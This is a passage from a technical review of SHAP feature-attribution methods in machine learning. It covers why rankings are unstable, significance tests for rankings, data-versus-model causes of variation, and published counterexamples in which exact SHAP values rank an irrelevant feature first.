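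A smaller error doesn't always make the feature ranking more stable. For FT-Transformer on Give Me Some Credit, Hwang and colleagues found that this method reduced disagreement about the top feature from 42.9% to 32.0% of pairs. On German Credit and Diabetes, however, disagreement was slightly higher than with random backgrounds. For decision trees on Give Me Some Credit, the method's top three features differed from those obtained with the full background in 16% of comparisons, versus 6% with random rows.

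Kelodjou and colleagues make the choice of coalitions less random. Their method, ST-SHAP, completes each layer before it starts the next and samples only within the last one. With 15 features, a budget of 30 or 240 coalitions fills whole layers, so every run uses the same coalitions. In their experiments, repeated runs with these budgets selected the same features. The method doesn't address variation from redrawing the background.

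Repeatable SHAP estimates can still be wrong. Suppose a prediction requires features A, B and C, and the model ignores a fourth feature, D. The exact SHAP values are 1/3 for each of A, B and C and 0 for D. Using only layer 1, ST-SHAP averages what each feature adds when it comes first and when it comes last, which gives 1/2 for each of A, B and C and 0 for D. These values add up to 1.5 instead of 1, so ST-SHAP subtracts 1/8 from each of the four. This leaves A, B and C with 3/8 each and gives the unused feature D a value of −1/8.

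Kelodjou and colleagues compared layer-1 values with exact SHAP values on five datasets. The two agreed almost perfectly for Boston house prices. For a random forest on credit-card data, the average rank correlation (Kendall's tau) was 0.64, so about 18% of feature pairs were in the wrong order. On average, the layer-1 values also explained only 2% of the variation in the exact values.

In *Corr-SHAP*, El Hamdi, Charaabi and colleagues (2026) sample fewer coalitions of highly correlated features and report more stable rankings. By default, their method also replaces missing features with their expected values given the known ones. This changes the value function as well as the sampling, so lower variance alone doesn't make the method a better estimator of marginal SHAP.

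### Guarantees for rankings

Goldwasser and Hooker (2024), in *Statistical Significance of Feature Importance Rankings*, test whether sampling noise could explain the observed feature ranking. Their procedure compares the top feature with every lower one, then repeats this for the second feature, and stops at the first rank it can't verify. When the runner-up is the closest competitor, the difference between the two shares must exceed 1.96 standard errors to pass the test at the 5% level.

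Their StableSHAP algorithm continues sampling until it verifies the top ranks or reaches its limit. When it can't separate features $i$ and $j$, it estimates how many samples each one needs:

$$n' = \left(\frac{z}{\hat\phi_i - \hat\phi_j}\right)^2 (\sigma_i^2 + \sigma_j^2),$$

where $z$ is 1.96 at the 5% level and $\sigma_i$ is the standard deviation of what feature $i$ adds to different sampled coalitions. If both standard deviations are 0.2, a gap of 0.02 between the shares requires about 770 samples per feature, and a gap of 0.002 requires about 77,000. No amount of sampling will separate two features that are exactly equal.

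Goldwasser and Hooker tested their methods on 30 rows from each of five datasets, with 50 runs per row. The error rate never exceeded the chosen limit. On German Credit, the test at the 5% level could not verify even the top feature for more than a quarter of the rows. SPRT-SHAP, a more conservative algorithm that works with KernelSHAP, failed to verify the order of the top five features in nine of ten settings. If all runs use the same background rows, a guarantee on the error rate applies only to the ranking for that background.

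### Reporting several runs

Hwang and colleagues recommend reporting how explanations vary over several runs. They illustrate this with a German Credit applicant whom FT-Transformer gives a 94% probability of being a bad credit risk:

| Feature | Median share | Range of shares | Range of ranks | Runs in top three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Savings status | 0.055 | 0.028 to 0.065 | 1 to 4 | 3 of 5 |
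| Checking account status | 0.050 | 0.025 to 0.065 | 1 to 5 | 3 of 5 |
| Credit amount | 0.042 | 0.018 to 0.088 | 1 to 6 | 3 of 5 |
| Credit history | 0.038 | 0.005 to 0.047 | 3 to 11 | 3 of 5 |
| Loan duration | 0.020 | 0.015 to 0.070 | 2 to 5 | 2 of 5 |
| Existing credits | 0.004 | 0.004 to 0.084 | 2 to 11 | 1 of 5 |

A lender who ran SHAP once could have given this applicant any of the six features as one of the three main reasons. Near ties don't fully explain the variation, since the share attributed to existing credits differed by a factor of about 20 between runs. Hwang and colleagues call a feature stable if it reaches the top three in at least four of five runs. By this measure the applicant is an extreme case, with no stable features, while the typical applicant in the dataset has three.

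Five runs are too few to classify features reliably. A feature that reaches the top three 70% of the time would still count as stable in about half of five-run reports. Publishing all the runs at least makes it harder to pick the seed that gives the most convenient explanation, which Baniecki and colleagues warn about.

Averaging repeated runs can also improve the estimate. When the explainer evaluates every coalition, averaging five runs with 100 random background rows each gives the same SHAP values as one run with all 500 rows. An analyst can therefore report the average as the best estimate and use the spread between runs to show how uncertain it is, with about the same amount of computation as the single 500-row run.

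## Whether the instability comes from the data or from the method

When SHAP values change, some people blame correlated data and others blame SHAP. These explanations involve three claims, any of which could be true without the others. The first is that SHAP values should change with the data distribution because they are defined relative to it. The second is that correlated data do not determine a single model, so training can produce any of several models that use the features differently. The third is that SHAP values misrepresent what a fixed model does.

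Each claim calls for a different test:

| Claim | Keep the same | Change | Result that would support it |
|---|---|---|---|
| SHAP values should follow the distribution | Model and row | Background population | The values change with the population and return when the old one does |
| The data cannot single out one model | Data and explainer | Training run | Equally accurate models get different values, more so at high correlation |
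| SHAP misreports the model | Model, row and distribution | Nothing | Exact SHAP values conflict with an independent account of what the model does |

The last test is the hardest because it requires a way to determine what the model does without using SHAP. Many experiments compare attributions with the rule that generated the data, but a trained model may not have learned that rule.

### One model, different populations

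Barr, Xu and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Ground Truth Explainability on Tabular Data*, found a case where the effect of correlation came entirely from the background data. They generated two artificial datasets, each with two features, which were uncorrelated in one dataset and had a correlation of 0.5 in the other. The same rule, which depended mainly on the product $x_1x_2$, determined the labels in both. They trained a small neural network on each dataset, and the SHAP values looked smaller for the correlated data.

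Correlation had raised the average prediction, as it did for the model $f(x) = x_1x_2$ earlier, so there was less to explain in rows where the two features had the same sign.

Barr and colleagues then kept the network trained on correlated data but gave the explainer the uncorrelated rows as background. The SHAP values looked essentially the same as those of the network trained on uncorrelated data, so training on correlated data had not changed what the network learned. They compared only one network of each kind, by looking at contour plots. The rule also needed both features, so neither could replace the other, and retraining could do little to change the explanation.

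In another experiment, they added two columns that were linear combinations of the original features and two columns of random noise, then trained a new network. The SHAP values changed considerably, and summing them across columns did not restore the original ones. The new network could have spread its reliance over the redundant columns. But splitting information between columns can also change the SHAP values of a fixed model, so the experiment doesn't show which caused the change.

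A ranking can depend on the population even if the features are independent. Cifuentes, Bertossi and colleagues, in *The Distributional Uncertainty of the SHAP Score in Explainable Machine Learning* (2024), study a classifier that accepts anyone with at most one of three attributes. We can think of these as warning flags $x$, $y$ and $z$ on a loan application. For an applicant with no flags, the exact SHAP value of $z$ is

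$$\phi_z = \tfrac{1}{6}\,p_z\,(3p_x + 3p_y - 4p_xp_y),$$

where $p_x$, $p_y$ and $p_z$ are the proportions of applicants with each flag. If half of all applicants have $x$ and half have $y$, the ranking depends on how common $z$ is:

| Applicants with flag $z$ | SHAP value of $z$ | SHAP value of $x$ and of $y$ |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 0.08 | 0.15 |
| 75% | 0.25 | 0.19 |

Not having a flag sets an applicant further apart from the average if most people have it.

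In practice, the proportions are uncertain. Cifuentes and colleagues reduced the eight features of the California Housing data to yes/no values and trained a decision tree. They then used small samples to estimate a range for the proportion of "yes" values in each feature. Because a SHAP value is linear in each proportion separately, its extremes occur where every proportion is at one end of its range, so checking the 256 combinations of endpoints is enough to find them.

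For one house, with samples of 0.4% of the data (about 80 rows), income and closeness to the ocean were the top two features in all 256 combinations. Closeness to the ocean ranked first in 252 of them and income in the other four. With samples of 6.4%, closeness to the ocean always ranked first. Among 20 houses, four still had an uncertain top three with samples of 6.4%, and half had an uncertain full ranking with samples of 12.8%.

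The endpoints are extreme cases, not equally likely outcomes, so four combinations out of 256 does not mean a 1.6% probability. The method also assumes independent features, although Cifuentes and colleagues see no reason to expect independence in housing data. Their results therefore show how uncertain a ranking can be even without correlated features, retraining or sampling of coalitions.

### Seven datasets and seven training runs

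To separate the effect of training from that of the sample, Caraker and colleagues combined seven data seeds with seven model seeds at a correlation of 0.9. Each data seed gave a new sample from the same linear process, and each model seed gave a new run of the training and selection procedure. They computed the global importance of all 50 features in each of the 49 combinations and divided the variation between its sources:

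| Source of variation | One tuned model | Average over models (DASH) |
|---|---|---|
| Model selection | 40.6% | 16.2% |
| Data draw | 37.6% | 73.6% |
| Remainder | 21.8% | 10.2% |

The remainder includes other noise and any effect that depends on a particular combination of sample and training run. For one tuned model, the training run accounted for about as much of the variation as the sample did (40.6% versus 37.6%). Caraker and colleagues call this variation "model-dominated", but with only seven seeds of each kind, the difference could easily be due to chance.

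Averaging reduced total variation by 65%. The part from model selection fell by 86% and the part from the data draw by 31%, so the data draw accounts for a larger share of a much smaller total, even though averaging did not make SHAP more sensitive to the sample. The paper gives the reduction for model selection as 60%, but that is the fall in its share of the total. In a separate check with the data held fixed, the mean Spearman correlation between training runs was 0.978 for the tuned model and 0.995 for DASH.

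Different training runs on the same data gave different rankings, which is good evidence that the choice among models causes much of the instability. Caraker and colleagues go further and conclude that the problem lies in explaining a single boosted model, not in SHAP. But the experiment can't rule out a systematic error in SHAP. It used the same kind of SHAP in all 49 combinations, so such an error would have affected all of them without adding to the variation.

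The experiment also can't rule out correlation as the underlying condition. Every new data draw came from the same distribution, with the same coefficients and a correlation of 0.9 within groups. Because the correlation never changed, it can't explain why the 49 results differed, but it may explain why they differed so much.

With least squares, the variance of the difference between two estimated coefficients is ten times as large when the features have a correlation of 0.9 as when they have a correlation of zero. Correlation can therefore increase the table's figure for variation from the data draw. It also increases the number of equally good models, which can add to the variation from model selection. Measuring the contribution of correlation would require repeating the crossed experiment at several correlations, including zero.

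### A simulation by Bank of England staff

In *Explainability in machine learning* (June 2026), a post on the Bank of England's staff blog, Cickovic and Serafino argue that popular explanation methods fail when features are even mildly correlated. They generated two datasets of 50,000 rows and 50 features, one with independent features and one with correlated ones. Most of the correlations were weak, with a median absolute value of about 0.20, but some were stronger. In both datasets, the outcome was a linear combination of the features plus noise.

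They trained four models on each dataset: linear regression, a random forest, gradient boosting and a neural network. They then ranked the features with SHAP, LIME and two other methods, and compared the top ten with the ranking given by the coefficients that generated the data. Across 500 runs, the Spearman correlation was close to 1 for independent features. For correlated features, the median typically fell to between 0.3 and 0.8, and some runs had negative correlations.

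Cickovic and Serafino take this as evidence that the methods obscure what drives a model's behaviour. But the generating coefficients describe how the features produce the outcome, and a trained model may use the features differently. An explanation that correctly shows that a forest relies on a correlated substitute scores worse than one that omits it. The lower scores could come from what the models learned, from the explanations, or from both.

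Linear regression lets us separate these causes. If all features have the same spread, marginal SHAP ranks their global importance by the absolute size of their fitted coefficients. Apart from sampling noise, this ranking can then be wrong only if the regression puts the coefficients in the wrong order of absolute size.

With 50,000 rows, the regression should make very small errors. For standardized features, the standard error of coefficient $j$ is

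$$\frac{\sigma}{\sqrt{n(1-R_j^2)}},$$

where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the noise, $n$ is the number of rows and $R_j^2$ is the proportion of feature $j$'s variance that the other features can predict. For $\sigma = 1$, this gives:

| Relation between the 50 features | $R_j^2$ | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0 | 0.0045 |
| Every pair has a correlation of 0.2 | 0.19 | 0.0050 |
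| The others predict 90% of each feature | 0.90 | 0.014 |
| The others predict 99% of each feature | 0.99 | 0.045 |

If the coefficients differ by 0.1, a regression would almost always order them correctly, even in the third case. A correlation of 0.2 between every pair raises the standard error by only 11%. Therefore, mild correlation alone can't explain a large fall in agreement for linear regression with marginal SHAP.

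If the agreement did fall that far for linear regression, something else must have caused the drop. Some features may have been almost fully predictable from combinations of the others, which is possible among 50 features even if most pairs are weakly correlated. The regression may have included a penalty, or the features may have had different spreads in the two datasets. Noise or closely spaced coefficients could contribute, but they would also have lowered the agreement for independent features.

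The type of SHAP also matters. Cickovic and Serafino don't state in the post which type they used, but they describe conditional SHAP as largely impractical, which suggests they used marginal SHAP. Conditional SHAP could disagree with the generating coefficients even for a perfectly fitted model, because it credits a feature for the information that feature carries about other features.

Comparing each SHAP ranking with the linear regression's fitted coefficients would show how much of the disagreement arose in training. The simulation is a useful warning for researchers who want to know what drives an outcome, because an error in either the model or the explanation will mislead them. The simulation is weaker evidence for a lender that needs to explain what its own model did.

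### A ground truth that depends on correlation

The choice of standard also affects the results in *Feature Importance Depends on Properties of the Data* (Ayad, Bonnier and colleagues, 2025). They tested six explanation methods, including three versions of SHAP, on 24 artificial datasets with two features. The datasets differed in the correlation between the features, the proportion of labels flipped at random, and whether the label depended on both features or only on $x_1$. The SHAP methods agreed closely with one another but differed more from the ground truth than the other methods did.

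When labels depend only on $x_1$, this ground truth assigns $x_1$ an importance of 1 and $x_2$ an importance equal to the correlation between them. At a correlation of 0.9, $x_2$ should therefore get almost as much credit as $x_1$. Yet the decision tree that Ayad and colleagues trained on this dataset classified every test row correctly with an importance of zero for $x_2$. Marginal SHAP would correctly give $x_2$ no credit for such a tree's predictions, but this would count as an error when compared with the ground truth.

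The scoring has two further problems. Ayad and colleagues scale each explanation's attributions to sum to 1, but the true values, 1 and 0.9, sum to 1.9, so no method could match them. They also multiply the true importance by the proportion of flipped labels. When 50% are flipped, the labels are random, yet both features' assigned true importance is twice what it is at 25%. These results therefore don't show that SHAP misreports the models.

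A more useful result is the importance that the models themselves assigned to the two features. This measure comes from how much each split improves the separation of the classes, and does not involve SHAP. For labels without noise that depend only on $x_1$, it was:

| Correlation | Decision tree, $x_1$ and $x_2$ | Random forest, $x_1$ and $x_2$ |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 and 0 | 0.84 and 0.16 |
| 0.1 | 1.00 and 0 | 0.83 and 0.17 |
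| 0.9 | 1.00 and 0 | 0.61 and 0.39 |
| 1 | 1.00 and 0 | 0.49 and 0.51 |

All eight models had an accuracy of 1.00. Correlation changed which features the forest used but did not affect the tree, so the data did not determine how a perfectly accurate model would use $x_2$. If the SHAP ranking changed between the tree and the forest, it would reflect a real difference between the two models.

### Observation bias and structural bias

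Zhao, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Error Analysis of Shapley Value-Based Model Explanations*, divide the error of a SHAP estimate into two parts. Let $\phi$ be the exact conditional SHAP value, $\hat\phi_N$ an estimate from $N$ rows, and $\hat\phi_\infty$ the value that the same method would give with unlimited data. Then

$$\hat\phi_N - \phi = \underbrace{(\hat\phi_N - \hat\phi_\infty)}_{\text{observation bias}} + \underbrace{(\hat\phi_\infty - \phi)}_{\text{structural bias}}.$$

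Observation bias comes from having too few rows. In one example, the model is $f(x) = 10x_2$, the features are independent with mean 0, and a sample of 100 rows contains one outlier, $(5, 1)$. To estimate the average output when only $x_1 = 5$ is known, a simple method averages over all rows with that value. Only the outlier has it, so the estimate is 10. The unused feature $x_1$ therefore gets a share of 5, although its exact share is zero.

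Structural bias comes from a wrong assumption, such as treating correlated features as independent, and more data will not remove it. Reducing either structural bias or observation bias often increases the other. Assuming independence makes estimation easier but ignores the correlations, while modeling them flexibly requires more data. In tests on bike rentals and census incomes, marginal SHAP estimates stabilized with about 1,000 background rows. On the census data, a conditional estimator based on a neural network still had a noticeably larger observation bias with 10,000 rows.

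The size of the structural bias depends on treating conditional SHAP as correct. Zhao and colleagues stored working time twice in the census data, as hours and as minutes per week, and trained an XGBoost model. Marginal SHAP gave credit only to hours, which they count as an error because both columns contain the same information. But the model probably never used the minutes column, since it would add nothing once the model had used hours. If so, marginal SHAP correctly described what the model used, while Zhao and colleagues wanted the attributions to reflect the information in each column.

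A classifier trained to distinguish real rows from SHAP's hybrid rows flagged 54% of the marginal hybrids in the bike data and 45% in the census data as unlike real rows. These rates show how often marginal SHAP tests a model on unfamiliar feature combinations, but not how much the SHAP values would change without those combinations.

Another test added a column of random noise to the data that the conditional estimator learned from. The noise was unrelated to every other feature, so its exact SHAP value is zero under both the marginal and conditional definitions. But the estimator gave the column high importance for rows with rare noise values. The method therefore misreported a fixed model, though the error came from the estimate and not from the definition of SHAP.

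### Exact SHAP values without correlation

A stronger challenge to SHAP comes from examples with no correlation, retraining or estimation error. In *SHAP scores fail pervasively even when Lipschitz succeeds*, Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva (2024) calculate SHAP values exactly, assuming that features are independent and all their values are equally likely. Marginal and conditional SHAP are identical under these assumptions.

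One of their functions could describe the price of car insurance. Customers on a fixed tariff pay €1,000. On the variable tariff, daily drivers pay €1,200 and occasional drivers pay €400. All four kinds of customer are equally common, so the average price is €900. To explain the €1,000 that a daily driver on the fixed tariff pays, SHAP uses these values:

| Known features | Expected price |
|---|---|
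| None | €900 |
| Fixed tariff | €1,000 |
| Daily driver | €1,100 |
| Both | €1,000 |

Learning the tariff raises the expected price by €100 if it comes first and lowers it by €100 if it comes second, so the tariff's SHAP value is zero. Learning the driving habits adds €200 if they come first and nothing if they come second, so their SHAP value is €100, the whole difference from the average. Yet this customer would pay €1,000 however often they drove, and only a change of tariff could alter the price.

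Létoffé and colleagues measure relevance with abductive explanations. An abductive explanation is a set of features that guarantees the prediction whatever values the other features take, and that loses this guarantee if any feature is removed. A feature is relevant if it belongs to at least one such set. In the insurance example, the only such set contains just the tariff, so the tariff is relevant and driving habits are irrelevant, but SHAP ranks driving habits above the tariff.

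The exact zero depends on the assumption that half of all customers drive daily. If $p$ is the proportion on the fixed tariff and $q$ the proportion of daily drivers, and the two are independent, the shares in euros are

$$\phi_{\text{tariff}} = 200(1-p)(1-2q), \qquad \phi_{\text{driving}} = 400(1-p)(1-q).$$

With $p = 0.5$ and 40% of customers driving daily ($q = 0.4$), the tariff gets €20 and driving gets €120. Driving ranks first for any $q$ below 0.75, so the reversal does not require a uniform distribution. If 90% of customers drive daily, the tariff gets −€80 and driving gets €20, so the tariff ranks first by absolute value. The ranking still depends on the population, but not on correlation between the features.

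Huang and Marques-Silva had made a similar argument about classifiers in *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023). One could object that they had treated class labels as numbers and that their examples might be rare. The 2024 paper therefore extends the argument to models that predict quantities, including Lipschitz continuous functions, whose output can change only at a limited rate, and functions that can be differentiated any given number of times. It also proves that for any number of features from four upwards, there is a yes/no classifier in which an irrelevant feature has the largest absolute SHAP value.

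These proofs show that such functions exist, but not how often training produces one. The SHAP values in the counterexamples are the same every time, so the counterexamples concern what a stable SHAP value means and don't explain unstable rankings.

### Relevance and contribution

*Refutation of Shapley Values for XAI* (2023) argues that the SHAP values in such examples would mislead people under any interpretation, which is its answer to another possible reply, that relevance and SHAP measure different things. It also notes that researchers have justified Shapley values by promising that a feature with no influence on a prediction gets zero.

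The null-player property guarantees zero attribution only for a feature that never changes the value function. In the insurance example, driving habits do change the expected price when the tariff is unknown, so giving them a nonzero attribution is consistent with the property. The example does refute the promise that a feature with no influence gets zero attribution if "no influence" means that changing the feature would not change this customer's price. A user who wants to know what would change the price, or what guarantees it, needs a different method.

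*Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution* (Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva, 2026) proposes keeping the Shapley formula but replacing the value function. The new function equals 1 if the known features guarantee the prediction and 0 otherwise. In the insurance example, the tariff then gets a share of 1 and driving gets 0. These shares no longer show whether a feature raised or lowered the price, or by how much. For numerical predictions, the user must also decide how large a change counts as a different prediction.

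Létoffé and colleagues compared this method with the SHAP software on 11 datasets. They scored how well the two agreed on the top five features, from 0 to about 1, giving more weight to the highest ranks. The average score was below 0.55 for nine of the datasets. These scores show only that the two methods disagree, but Létoffé and colleagues treat them as evidence against SHAP. That judges one method by the other's definition, as in the dispute between marginal and conditional SHAP.

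Correlated features are a problem for the new value function too. Suppose the model returns $x_1$, and $x_2$ is an exact copy of it in every real row. If knowing a feature has to guarantee the prediction for all conceivable rows, only $x_1$ does so, and the shares are 1 and 0. If the guarantee has to hold only for the rows in a dataset, as in the version Létoffé and colleagues use for complex models, either column is enough and each gets 1/2. Marginal and conditional SHAP give these same two answers. The dataset version is also unreliable when data are sparse. If a column has a different value in every row, such as a customer number, knowing it always guarantees the prediction within the dataset, even if the model doesn't use that column.
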